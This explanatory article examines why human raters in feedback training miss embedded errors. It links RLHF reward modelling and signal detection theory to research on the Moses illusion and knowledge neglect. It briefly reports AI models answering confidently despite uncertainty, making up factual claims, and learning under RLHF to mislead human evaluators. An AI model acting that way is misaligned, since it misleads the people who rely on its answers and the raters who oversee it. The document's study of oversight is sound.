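# Why human raters miss embedded errors and what it means for feedback training

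## What do raters do in feedback training, and what is an embedded error?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of what the models write. Companies pay people, known as raters, to compare outputs, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of output raters preferred. How well this works depends on raters noticing what is wrong with an output. Psychologists have known since 1981 that readers often miss a false detail in a sentence even when they know the fact that contradicts it. The best-known laboratory example is the Moses illusion. If raters miss such details too, answers containing them can enter the training data marked as good.

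An embedded error is a false or faulty detail inside an output that is otherwise fluent and mostly correct. Suppose a user asks a model why the Earth has seasons and gets this (invented) answer:

> Seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, which is about 23.4 degrees. In June the northern hemisphere leans towards the Sun, so it gets longer days and more direct sunlight. In December the southern hemisphere leans towards the Sun, which is why Christmas in Sydney falls in the middle of winter. Distance has little to do with it, since the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January.

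The answer is right except for the part about Sydney, where Christmas falls in summer. Most adults know that, and the first half of the same sentence implies it. To catch the mistake, a rater has to read closely enough to see that the sentence places Sydney's winter in December, not just notice that it mentions Christmas, winter and the southern hemisphere. The rater then has to recall what December is like in Australia and compare the two. The answer makes about eight claims in four sentences, and the rater doesn't know which of them is wrong, or whether any is. A rater who finds the error still has to decide how much it should count against a good explanation.

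Current models still produce confident errors. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made up factual claims slightly more often. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently despite being unsure.

### From two outputs to a trained model

In RLHF, a model that has already been through earlier training writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses between them. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters usually answer on a scale, for instance five points running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work at Anthropic used eight points, which does not allow a tie. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary preference label that records which answer the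 rater preferred. Raters work from long written instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. A typical contract with a data company might run for six weeks, with labels arriving in weekly batches.

A preference label doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. One rater may miss the mistake about Sydney, and another may notice it but still prefer the answer to a vague or rambling one, yet both give the same label. The preferred answer isn't necessarily correct, either. Lambert points out that it is often just the better of the two, and that sometimes both are wrong.

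Developers next train a reward model on many such labels. This is a second model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score r. Labels are choices and scores are numbers, so something has to connect them, and the usual link is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

When the two scores are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half. If A leads by one point, the probability is about 73 percent, and if A leads by three points, it is about 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

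The formula makes the strong assumptions that the quality of an output is one number, the same for every rater, and that the chance of a choice depends only on the gap between two such numbers. If raters prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four, the formula implies that they prefer A to C nine times out of ten, because the odds multiply. It treats disagreement between raters only as chance, which grows as the scores get closer. It has no term for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, so if most of them miss the same kind of error, the reward model can learn to score that error as harmless.

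Researchers disagree about whether these assumptions suit language at all. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that the model was first developed for matching players in games, and that it remains unclear why it should turn comparisons of text into usable scores. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, starts from a more basic result, the von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem, under which a single utility number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms. The lecture lists ways in which raters' preferences break these axioms: they drift during labelling, change with framing, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one.

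In the last step, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes fresh outputs, and the reward model scores them. An optimizer then changes the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In one widely used algorithm, GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the spread, so that answers above the average get a push upwards and answers below it a push downwards. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from a reference model. No person reads the answers at this stage. Whatever raters rewarded or overlooked while labelling now acts on the policy through the scores. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the labelled pairs themselves. They depend on the labels just as much.)

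According to Lambert, a core intuition for why feedback training works so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is plausible for whole answers, since someone who couldn't write a clear account of the seasons can still see that it is better than a muddled one. It is less plausible for a single detail. To reject the claim about Sydney, a rater needs the same fact that a writer would need to get it right, and has to recall it without the prompting that comes from composing the sentence.

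### Where human judgment still enters in late 2026

Developers now have several other sources of reward and rely on them heavily in mathematics and programming. Where a program can check the result, they use verifiable rewards, which depend on comparing a final answer with a known solution or on compiling the code and running tests on it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, put short mathematics problems, executable code and constraint puzzles in this group. Fully open-ended writing often has neither a single right answer nor a rule-based checker, so people evaluate it by preference, or models trained to reproduce those preferences do. Other tasks fall in between because they allow a partial check, for instance against a reference answer. The explanation of the seasons is one of these. Somebody could list the facts it ought to contain,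 but would have to write a new list for the next question.

Checking only the final result can also miss errors in the reasoning. A solution can reach the right number through a false statement, and a user who reads the solution to learn from it gets that false statement too. Yang and colleagues note that the outcome may reveal little about where the reasoning went wrong.

AI feedback is the other main supplement, in which a language model produces the preference labels or scores, often from written principles or a checklist. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, as an example, but describes most providers as still heavily dependent on RLHF and disclosing little about the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone, but that human feedback remains central. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026),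 in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, see reliance on RLHF growing because it is hard to build a reliable checker for many realistic language tasks.

Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stages of training. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

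Human judgments also reach models indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, has an RLHF stage that uses no new human labels. Its developers took prompts but not labels from a public preference dataset, and used an existing open reward model to score everything the policy wrote. That reward model was trained on a large collection of preferences, so any errors missed in that collection could affect the policy even though the developers hired no raters.

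Some of the human work has moved from choosing answers to writing the standards for them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means roughly "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a content writer who took work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took several hours. On the next project, the writer rated real chatbot conversations on points such as how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Demand seems to be holding up, since The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion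 as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports plans for an office in Asia next year.

So the tasks that still rely on human judgment are mostly those where a model explains, advises, summarizes or converses. These tasks also produce long stretches of fluent prose, with many places where a detail could be wrong.

### Three reasons for a miss

A miss occurs when a rater accepts an output that contains an error. This can happen in three ways, and small changes to the answer about the seasons illustrate each one.

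A rater may miss an error because they don't know the fact. If the answer had given the Earth's tilt as 26.4 degrees, many people would not have remembered the correct figure. The rater may also lack the time or access to check. If the answer had put the Earth closest to the Sun in early March, a rater who doubted it could have checked with a quick search, but only if the job allowed it. Some claims rest on a document or code that the rater cannot open. Finally, the rater may know the fact but not apply it, as with Christmas in Sydney. Psychologists call this failure to apply what one knows "knowledge neglect".

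A preference label looks the same whether the rater didn't know the relevant fact, couldn't check it, or knew it but failed to use it. To tell whether people who missed an error knew the fact, researchers need a knowledge check, a separate question such as in which season Christmas falls in Australia. To find out whether raters lacked time or access to sources, researchers have to provide more and see whether the results change. The remedies also differ. Hiring experts helps when raters don't know the fact, and a search engine and a slower pace help when they can't check it, but neither has an obvious benefit for raters who already know the fact and feel no doubt.

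Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI outputs that they could not judge reliably unaided. In one method, a second model points out possible flaws in an answer. In another, called debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Researchers usually pursue these methods because some tasks are hard to evaluate. Yang and colleagues expect that as tasks approach or pass expert level, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors. Spotting the slip about Sydney takes far less than expert knowledge, but a rater could still miss it.

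### Hits, misses and false alarms

Studies of error detection often give the detection rate, the share of errors that readers report. This number can mislead on its own, since a rater who objected to every answer would score 100 percent. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for such judgments, therefore also counts answers without errors. An error that the rater reports is a hit, one that the rater doesn't report is a miss, and a report of an error that isn't there is a false alarm.

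Suppose that three raters, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each read 200 answers, of which 100 contain one embedded error and 100 contain none.

| Rater | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Clean answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 40 | 10 | 90 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Ben | 80 | 20 | 24 | 76 | 1.55 | -0.07 |
| Cleo | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Sensitivity measures how well a rater tells faulty answers from clean ones. It is usually calculated as d′ = z(hit rate) - z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Response bias measures how readily the rater reports an error. It is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values, and a positive value means the rater is reluctant to report errors. Ben and Ana have practically the same sensitivity, but Ben reports errors more readily, catching 20 more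 errors than Ana and also objecting to 14 more sound answers. Cleo has higher sensitivity than either of them, catching as many errors as Ben with no more false alarms than Ana.

Any proposal to make raters more careful, such as warning them that some answers contain mistakes, could make Ana rate like Cleo, or only like Ben. When errors are rare, rating like Ben adds far more false alarms than detected errors. If 50 answers in 1,000 contained an error, Ben would find 40 of them at these rates and wrongly flag 228 sound answers, while Ana would find 30 and wrongly flag 95. With embedded errors, a rater may also flag a faulty answer for the wrong reason, for example by objecting to the true statement about January and missing the error about Sydney. A study that records only "error" or "no error" would count that as a hit.

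The meaning of "false positive" also varies between fields. In psychology, the thing to detect is the error, so a false positive is a false alarm, where a rater flags something correct as wrong. Some AI papers instead treat approval as the positive result. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a "false positive rate" for wrong outputs that its human evaluators accepted as right, which are misses in signal-detection terms.

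## Why do people overlook errors that they know enough to correct?

The mistake about Christmas in Sydney is similar to the one in a question psychologists have asked for more than forty years: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", though most of them know that it was Noah who filled the Ark in the Bible. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported the effect in 1981, in *From Words to Meaning: A Semantic Illusion*. Psychologists now call it a semantic illusion when someone misses a wrong word because its meaning is close to that of the right one.

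### Erickson and Mattson's three experiments

In the first experiment, Erickson and Mattson showed people questions on a computer screen, one every five seconds. Four of the questions contained a wrong name, as the Moses question does. Everyone was warned that some questions might be distorted and have no answer. The researchers also checked whether people knew the correct names (asking, for instance, who took the animals on the Ark) and left out cases where they didn't. People still answered 52.3 percent of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach's summary in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020).

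Perhaps a question about a number draws attention away from the name. In their second experiment, Erickson and Mattson therefore turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked whether each was true or false. The rate fell from 52.3 to 26.5 percent, but people were also now reading from a printed booklet. When Erickson and Mattson later put ordinary questions in a booklet, the rate was 35.8 percent, according to a table of past results in Büttner's (2002) doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark*. Much of the drop may therefore have come from the change of format.

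The third experiment varied the wrong name. Asking about Nixon and the Ark fooled nobody, but biblical names such as Adam and Abraham still fooled some readers. Büttner reports that names with a similar meaning fooled readers 33.2 percent of the time, and names with a similar sound 13.5 percent. The figure for similar sound comes almost entirely from one question, since the four rates behind it were 0, 0, 1 and 53 percent. Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3 percent for the related names in this experiment, but that may be a slip, since it is the same number as in the first experiment and conflicts with Büttner's more detailed table. The Nixon result shows that readers take in the name to some extent, since Nixon would otherwise pass as easily as Moses.

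Popular accounts often give a higher figure. *The illusion of Moses, or why it is easier to deceive ourselves* (2021) reports that 80 percent of people missed the error in the 1981 study, but none of the averages from the three experiments is close to that. The figure could be the rate for the Moses question alone, in which case the other three questions in the first experiment would have averaged about 43 percent. However, neither Büttner nor Speckmann and Unkelbach give a separate rate for the Moses question. The safer figure for the original experiment is the average, 52.3 percent of distorted questions.

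### Four possible causes

Ten years later, in *Locus of the Moses Illusion* (1991), Lynne Reder and G. Kusbit tried to find where the failure happens. They considered four possibilities, which Kamas, Reder and Ayers review in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (1996). People might notice the error and politely ignore it, never take in the wrong word, or fail to retrieve the fact that contradicts it. Or they might have both the word and the fact available but compare them too loosely.

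A reasonable guess is that people overlook errors out of politeness, as they often do in conversation. If a friend says "Tuesday" and obviously means Wednesday, it is often easier to answer the question they meant. But a polite listener has to notice the error and then set it aside, so if politeness is the explanation, reporting the error should be easier than ignoring it. Reder and Kusbit tested this with two sets of instructions. In the literal task, people had to answer "can't say" to a distorted question. In the gist task, they had to overlook any wrong word and answer the question as intended, so "two" was the correct answer to the Moses question.

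People were faster and made fewer errors in the gist task. In one of the experiments, Büttner's table shows 76 percent correct answers under gist instructions and 57 percent under literal ones. Speckmann and Unkelbach object that this argument assumes people remember and follow the instructions, and that the gist task may have been easier because it matches the low-effort way people normally read. But the literal task gives a more direct reason to doubt the politeness account. Across Reder and Kusbit's experiments, people doing the literal task still fell for 24 to 35 percent of the distorted questions, even though they had been asked to report errors and had no reason to keep quiet if they noticed that Moses was wrong. The illusion also turns up when people judge statements as true or false, where there is no questioner to help, and Speckmann and Unkelbach found it in nearly half of cases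 even though "can't say" was always one of the printed answers.

Skipping the wrong word doesn't explain the results either. Erickson and Mattson had people read the questions aloud, so they must at least have pronounced "Moses", and the illusion remained. Reder and Kusbit showed questions one word at a time and measured how long people spent on each. If people missed errors because they skipped the wrong word, they should have spent less time on it when they missed the error than when they caught it. They spent at least as long, and if anything slightly longer. Time spent on a word is only a rough guide to how well someone has understood it, so these results rule out skipping but don't show that readers worked out everything the name implies.

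Reder and Kusbit tested whether people miss these errors because they fail to recall the correct fact. They had people study the correct facts just before the questions, which should have prevented the errors if recall were the problem. In the gist task, studying raised correct answers from 74.7 to 96.2 percent in one experiment, so people had clearly learned the facts. But in the literal task, the illusion rate over two such experiments was 31 percent for studied facts and 35 percent for the rest. A person could read that Noah took two animals of each kind on the Ark, and shortly afterwards accept that Moses did.

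That left loose comparison, which Reder and her colleagues call partial matching.

### How partial matching works on one sentence

When someone reads the Moses question, the words "animals", "each kind" and "Ark" are enough to bring back the biblical story, its main character and the number two. The reader then compares the question with the story. "Ark" and "animals" fit exactly. "Moses" doesn't, but Moses has a lot in common with Noah. Both are men and leaders in the Old Testament who received commands from God involving water. According to Kamas and colleagues, people accept the question once its fit with the story passes a threshold, which depends on the situation. Moses often passes the threshold, and the reader answers "two". Nixon falls below it because he has almost nothing in common with Noah beyond being a man and a leader.

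*The Moses illusion* treats Park and Reder's account as the best supported. They describe detection as two passes. The first flags a possible mismatch, and the second inspects the suspicious word more carefully. On this account, people who miss the error usually never get to the second pass, because nothing in the first one prompted it.

This loose matching is useful most of the time, because people rarely meet a fact in exactly the words in which they learned it. Kamas and colleagues compare it to recognizing a person who looks a little different every day. It fails when the one part that doesn't fit is the part that matters. In the invented answer about the seasons, "December", "southern hemisphere", "Christmas", "Sydney" and "winter" all belong to the topic, and a reader who is satisfied with that will not notice that the answer combines them wrongly.

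A threshold also implies that people can catch more errors without getting better at telling wrong from right. Kamas and colleagues tested this by having students study facts with one word in capitals. Students later fell for 24 percent of the distorted questions when the capitals had been on the critical word ("NOAH took two animals..."), compared with 33 percent when they had been on the answer ("Noah took TWO animals..."). But the students who had seen NOAH in capitals also did slightly worse on sound questions, answering 90 percent correctly against 94. Their sensitivity score, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.90 against 0.87, a difference that was not statistically significant. Capitalizing the critical word had mainly made students more willing to answer "can't say", like Ben compared with Ana in the previous section.

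Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, proposed an alternative to partial matching in which the sound of a name matters as well as its meaning. They asked people for the famous line that Louis Armstrong spoke on first stepping onto the moon. Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician, and the astronaut was Neil Armstrong. In Büttner's table, people answered correctly 77 percent of the time when the wrong name sounded like the right one, 67 percent when it was similar in meaning, 51 percent when it was similar in both ways, and 91 percent when it was unrelated. The effect is real, but it may not need a separate theory. "Armstrong" is the surname that belongs in a sentence about the moon landing, so partial matching would also lead us to expect errors. The experiments also didn't check what people knew, so some may not have known the right name.

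### Good-enough reading and neglected knowledge

Research on grammar points to the same habit of stopping early. Most readers of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" first take the deer to be what the man hunted, then reach "ran" and have to start again, since the deer must be the one running. When asked afterwards whether the man hunted the deer, many still say yes, although the sentence doesn't state this. In five experiments on sentences of this type, Christianson et al. (2001) found that part of the wrong first reading can remain alongside the corrected one.

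The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues call such reading "good enough". In their framework, people use quick rules of thumb to work out a sentence's meaning while a slower, fuller analysis runs alongside, and the quick result often arrives first. Anthony Sanford and Patrick Sturt similarly argued in *Depth of Processing in Language Comprehension* (2002) that readers often leave parts of a meaning vague when the task doesn't require them to settle it. Psychologists call this shallow processing.

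In earlier work, Sanford and Barton asked people where the survivors of an air crash should be buried, and 60 percent objected that survivors aren't buried. When another experiment asked about "the surviving dead", a contradiction within a single phrase, only 23 percent objected. The word "dead" fits with burial, which was enough to make the question seem sensible. In a version that varied the scenario, between 26 and 46 percent noticed the problem when the survivors came from a plane crash, depending on the wording, and between 73 and 93 percent when they came from a bicycle crash. People expect to hear about burials after a plane crash, so the question fits a familiar story.

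Good-enough reading and partial matching explain missed errors slightly differently. In good-enough reading, a reader may represent "Moses" only as some figure from the Old Testament, so the detail needed for the comparison is missing. In partial matching, the reader may understand that the sentence is about Moses but compare it too generously with the story of Noah. Either way, the reader stops checking when the sentence seems to make sense. The experiments on reading times and studied facts don't separate these two explanations, and both could be true on different occasions.

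Elizabeth Marsh and Sharda Umanath approached the problem as one of memory in *Knowledge Neglect* (2014). They use the term for the failure to notice an error one knows enough to correct, whatever the cause. In a typical case from Cantor and Marsh (2017), readers often see nothing wrong with a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean, but later show that they know it is the Pacific. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that missing such an error can also harm later memory for the fact.

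Researchers usually run the knowledge check after the main task, when people have already read the wrong version, and that lowers their score on the open question. Tiredness may lower it further. Some people who fail the check may therefore have known the fact when they missed the error, and excluding their answers removes real cases of knowledge neglect. But excluding failed questions seems to change the size of the illusion very little. In one of Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, it lowered the illusion rate only from 54 to 52 percent. So ignorance accounts for very few of these misses, at least on questions that researchers chose because most people know the answers.

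### Do readers register an error that they don't report?

If readers accept a partial match on the first pass and move on, an error they miss should not affect how they read. Eye movements can test this, because people slow down or look back when they have trouble with a text, even if they can't say why.

In one eye-tracking experiment, people read true/false statements, some of which contained a wrong term that was either closely or loosely related to the right one. Readers had immediate difficulty only when the wrong term was loosely related and they caught it. Slightly later, every kind of error caused difficulty, including errors that readers failed to report. *Your Very Helpful Brain in Action*, a study of wrongly used opposites such as "high" for "low", had a similar result: readers went back more often to wrong words that they didn't detect, and in a second experiment spent longer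 on them. Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007), in *Shallow semantic processing of text*, used sentences such as one about a woman bouncing around after taking too many "tranquillizing sedatives". Many readers didn't report the problem, but their eye movements gave some evidence that they detected it while reading.

Sanford's group at Glasgow found the opposite. In *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness* (2008), eye movements showed disruption only when readers also reported the error, which fits the idea that readers who missed it had processed the text too shallowly to register it. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, a thesis Sanford supervised, falls in between. Its four eye-tracking studies and one study of brain activity found some signs that readers process undetected errors unconsciously, but the effects were weak and needed replication.

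These results are easier to reconcile if the trace is real but small, because a small effect will show up in some experiments and not in others. Another problem is that whether an error counts as "undetected" depends on what people choose to report. A reader who felt that something was off but couldn't find it and said nothing would count as having missed the error, and would probably also have slowed down. Researchers can't use eye movements to tell this reader from one who had no conscious doubt. Asking people directly how sure they are would help.

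### Fast detection, slow detection and doubt

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) did this in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*. Their main target was a popular view of the illusion from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. On this view, intuition supplies "two", and only deliberate thought can correct it. Some tests of how reflective people are include Moses-type questions for this reason. In support of this view, people fall for the illusion more often when they have to keep something else in mind, and people with a larger working memory catch more errors. But this shows only that mental effort helps, and some people might still catch the error at once.

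Beucler and colleagues asked every question twice to separate fast answers from slow ones. In the first experiment, 100 Americans recruited online answered 20 multiple-choice trivia questions, half of them distorted. One asked who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball (it was Cinderella's). The options were the prince, the stepmother, "This question can't be answered in this form" and "Don't know". Before each question, participants memorized the positions of four crosses in a grid. They then had five seconds to give the first answer that came to mind. This left little time for reflection, because people in an earlier test without any pressure had needed 7.2 seconds on average to answer distorted questions correctly. After answering, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent and picked out the grid they had seen. They then answered the same question again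 with no time limit and no grid. The researchers dropped cases where someone missed the deadline or got the grid wrong.

The second experiment, with another 100 people, cut the time to four seconds and made the grid harder. The third used a different design, giving 200 people one block of fast questions and another of slow ones, with instructions to think as deeply as possible about the slow ones. About half of these people got close substitutes, such as Moses for Noah, and the others got more distant ones, such as Goliath.

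| Experiment | Distorted questions correct, fast | Distorted questions correct, slow | Confidence in wrong fast answers to distorted questions | Confidence in correct fast answers to sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 35.9% | 72.1% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 34.4% | 70.7% | 87.0% |
| 3, close substitutes | 13.5% | 30.1% | 74.3% | 89.2% |
| 3, distant substitutes | 28.9% | 47.2% | 73.4% | 88.8% |

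Some people caught errors quickly in both experiments. In the first, when people ended up with the correct answer to a distorted question, they had already given it under pressure 46.1 percent of the time on average. In the second, which had a tighter deadline, the figure was 28.1 percent, so correction by slow thought was more common than fast detection.

At least some of the fast correct answers seem to be real detections rather than guesses. With four options, a pure guesser would pick "can't be answered" a quarter of the time, which is more often than people did in the first two experiments. People also made errors on 14.1 percent of the sound questions in the fast round of the second experiment. If most of those errors had been "can't be answered", the 13.3 percent detection rate on distorted questions would be little evidence that people had noticed the distortions. But the confidence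 ratings make guessing an unlikely explanation. People who correctly rejected a distorted question at speed were 88.3 percent confident on average in the second experiment and 93.7 percent in the first. When they got a sound question wrong, which is where guesses would mostly end up, they were only 51.6 and 39.7 percent confident.

The confidence ratings also suggest that people may partly register errors that they miss. People who fell for a distorted question under time pressure were 15 to 18 points less confident than people who answered a sound question correctly. Part of this gap could come from ignorance, because the comparison leaves out people who got the sound question wrong and may not have known the answer. Including them, average confidence on sound questions in the first experiment still works out at about 85 percent, well above the 72.1 percent for people who fell for distorted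 questions. Something about the distorted questions made people less sure, even though they gave the wrong answer.

The errors didn't make people very unsure. Their average confidence in a wrong answer was over 70 percent, too high to suggest they suspected an error, and Beucler and colleagues don't claim that people had consciously detected one. Doubt was clearest among people who found the error on a second look. In the first two experiments, initial confidence was much lower when people went on to change their answer than when they kept it. People gave the wrong answer both times on more than 60 percent of distorted questions, and in those cases the drop in initial confidence was small. In the first experiment, that drop was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out "Don't know" answers.

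Beucler and colleagues explain their results as a competition between two intuitions. The question brings to mind "two" and, to some degree, Noah. The stronger intuition decides the answer, and people feel more doubt when the intuitions are closer in strength. The third experiment supports only part of this explanation. Distant substitutes like Goliath roughly doubled the share of fast correct answers, as expected if they make the Noah intuition more likely to be the stronger one. They should also have lowered confidence among people who still answered wrongly, but confidence was about the same with distant substitutes (73.4 percent) as with close ones (74.3 percent).

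In the experiments, the careful inspection in Park and Reder's account could apparently happen within a few seconds, while the person was busy remembering a grid, so detection need not be a slow second step. Slow thought still helped, raising correct answers in every experiment and more than doubling them in the second. But it often failed. In the third experiment, people who had unlimited time, were told to think as deeply as possible, and were warned that some questions were impossible to answer still got about 70 percent of the questions with close substitutes wrong. Extra time is useful for following up a doubt, and a reader who thinks the sentence is fine has no particular word to check.

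## What makes an embedded error easier or harder to notice?

People miss some wrong details far more often than others. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, 21 of 26 people (81 percent) missed the wrong name in the question about the Ark, according to Speckmann's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Meaningful Consequences as an Attenuation Strategy for the Truth Effect* (2022). That is well above the average for all the distorted questions, so the 80 percent figure in popular accounts probably comes from this one question.

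Closeness in meaning explains some of this variation, since many readers miss the error when the name is Moses and none miss it when the name is Nixon. Researchers have also studied factors other than the errors themselves by paying people for correct answers, making errors more common, testing experts, using fonts that are hard to read and repeating false claims. Some of these changes help readers, but none comes close to removing the illusion.

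### Payment

People in psychology experiments usually earn the same whether or not they read carefully, so they may miss errors because they have no reason to try. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this by paying for each answer. Their four experiments had 914 participants in total and used 40 multiple-choice trivia questions, half of them distorted. For the Moses question, the options were "two", "three", "can't say" and "don't know". The instructions explained that some questions had no answer and that "can't say" was the right choice for those.

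The first two experiments used this format without paying for individual answers. In the first, 98 students in Cologne took part for a chocolate bar. They gave the illusion answer (such as "two" for Moses) to 49 percent of the distorted questions and correctly chose "can't say" for 39 percent. They also raised false alarms, choosing "can't say" for 11 percent of the sound questions. The illusion answer always came first in the list, so the students may have clicked it out of habit. In the second experiment, with 200 Americans recruited online, half saw the options in a new random order each time. The random order made no significant difference, and the Americans gave illusion answers 53 percent of the time.

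The third and fourth experiments added financial incentives. All 613 students included in the analysis received 4 euros for taking part. One group could earn nothing more. The other two gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer, lost the same amount for each wrong one, and lost nothing for answering "don't know". A perfect score in the 30-cent group was worth an extra 12 euros.

| Average number of answers to 20 distorted questions | No extra pay | 15 cents | 30 cents |
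|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answer | 8.92 | 8.24 | 7.78 |
| "Can't say" (correct) | 8.75 | 8.96 | 9.13 |
| "Don't know" | 1.75 | 2.28 | 2.37 |
| Other wrong answer | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Extra pay made the students a little more cautious about answering but hardly any better at finding errors. Students in the 30-cent group gave about one fewer illusion answer than students without extra pay, but more than half of this difference became "don't know" answers and only a third became "can't say". The number of correct answers did not rise significantly. The hit rate went from 44 to 46 percent, while the false alarm rate stayed at 11 percent, since all three groups chose "can't say" on about 2.2 of the 20 sound questions.

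The drop in illusion answers was small and hard to detect. Speckmann and Unkelbach had planned to stop the third experiment after 150 people if the expected trend appeared, but it appeared only after they continued to more than 300. The fourth experiment showed a trend in the same direction that was not statistically significant. They calculate that they paid each student about 4 euros to avoid a single illusion answer.

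The penalty probably shaped these results, since students who felt unsure could avoid a loss by choosing "don't know". Rewarding only the errors people found might lead them to find more, but probably also to raise more false alarms. A one-off bonus for students differs from a wage that depends on careful work over months. Still, if people missed these errors mainly because they made too little effort, the chance to earn 12 euros on a short quiz should have made a visible difference.

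Rewording the correct option seems to have mattered about as much as the money. Some students might have read "can't say" as "I don't know the answer", so in the fourth experiment Speckmann and Unkelbach replaced it with "This question can't be answered in this form". Illusion answers fell from an average of 8.85 out of 20 in the third experiment to 7.77 in the fourth. The two experiments used different students, recruited at different times, so the new wording may not explain the whole drop. But some apparent misses could come from people who noticed a problem and weren't sure how to report it.

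### How common errors are

Bottoms and colleagues varied how many of the questions were distorted. People still overlooked many of the errors, but they caught more of them when errors were common.

A reader could catch more errors in this situation without reading any better. Signal detection theory shows how. Suppose a reader wants to judge as many answers correctly as possible, and has some feeling of how suspicious each answer seems. When half of the answers contain an error, the reader should report one whenever an error seems even slightly more likely than not. When only one answer in ten contains an error, most answers that seem slightly suspicious are actually fine, so the reader should wait for stronger evidence. If p is the share of answers with an error, the best response bias is

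c = ln((1 - p)/p)/d′

where d′ is the reader's sensitivity. Take a reader with a sensitivity of 1.5, which is about the same as Ana's and Ben's in the earlier example. With errors in half of the answers, c is 0, and the reader catches 77 percent of the errors and objects to 23 percent of the sound answers. With errors in one answer out of ten, c rises to about 1.5. The same reader now catches only 24 percent of the errors and objects to about 1 percent of the sound answers. The reader's ability is the same in both cases, and so is the goal of being right as often as possible.

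Real readers don't calculate this, and they usually don't know how common errors are. They can still learn from experience, because someone who has just found three errors has a reason to look for a fourth. This could explain the finding by Bottoms and colleagues, but frequent errors may also make people read more closely and so raise their sensitivity. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations from a higher detection rate alone. They would also need to know how the false alarm rate changed.

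Speckmann and Unkelbach distorted half of their questions, as did Beucler and colleagues. Ordinary text rarely contains so many errors. If people become less suspicious when errors are rare, these experiments underestimate how often the same people would miss the same errors in ordinary reading.

### Expertise

Experts should have an advantage in noticing errors because they have seen the facts of their field many times and can recall them easily. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested graduate students in biology and history, who answered questions from both fields while watching for errors. For example, they were asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil. The forty-niners were prospectors who went to California in 1849 to look for gold.

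Cantor and Marsh found that students fell for the illusion less often in their own field and were also less likely to repeat the errors later as answers. With this design, each group serves as a comparison for the other. The pattern doesn't suggest that historians are more careful readers than biologists, because they should then have caught more errors in both fields.

But the students still missed errors in their own field, even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined the wrong words. Words printed that way are hard to skip, so this supports the earlier evidence that people miss these errors even though they have read the wrong word. To notice the error, a historian who reads "oil" in bold still has to compare it with what the forty-niners were looking for, and answering "California" doesn't require that comparison.

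Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts often judge truth by quick rules of thumb instead of recalling the fact. Partial matching gives a similar explanation. California, 1849 and digging all fit the gold rush, and oil, like gold, is valuable and comes out of the ground. Expertise presumably makes "gold" come to mind more strongly, so "oil" is more likely to stand out. The experiment doesn't show whether expertise helps because historians know more history or because they have more practice doubting claims about it.

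### Fonts, typos and other surface features

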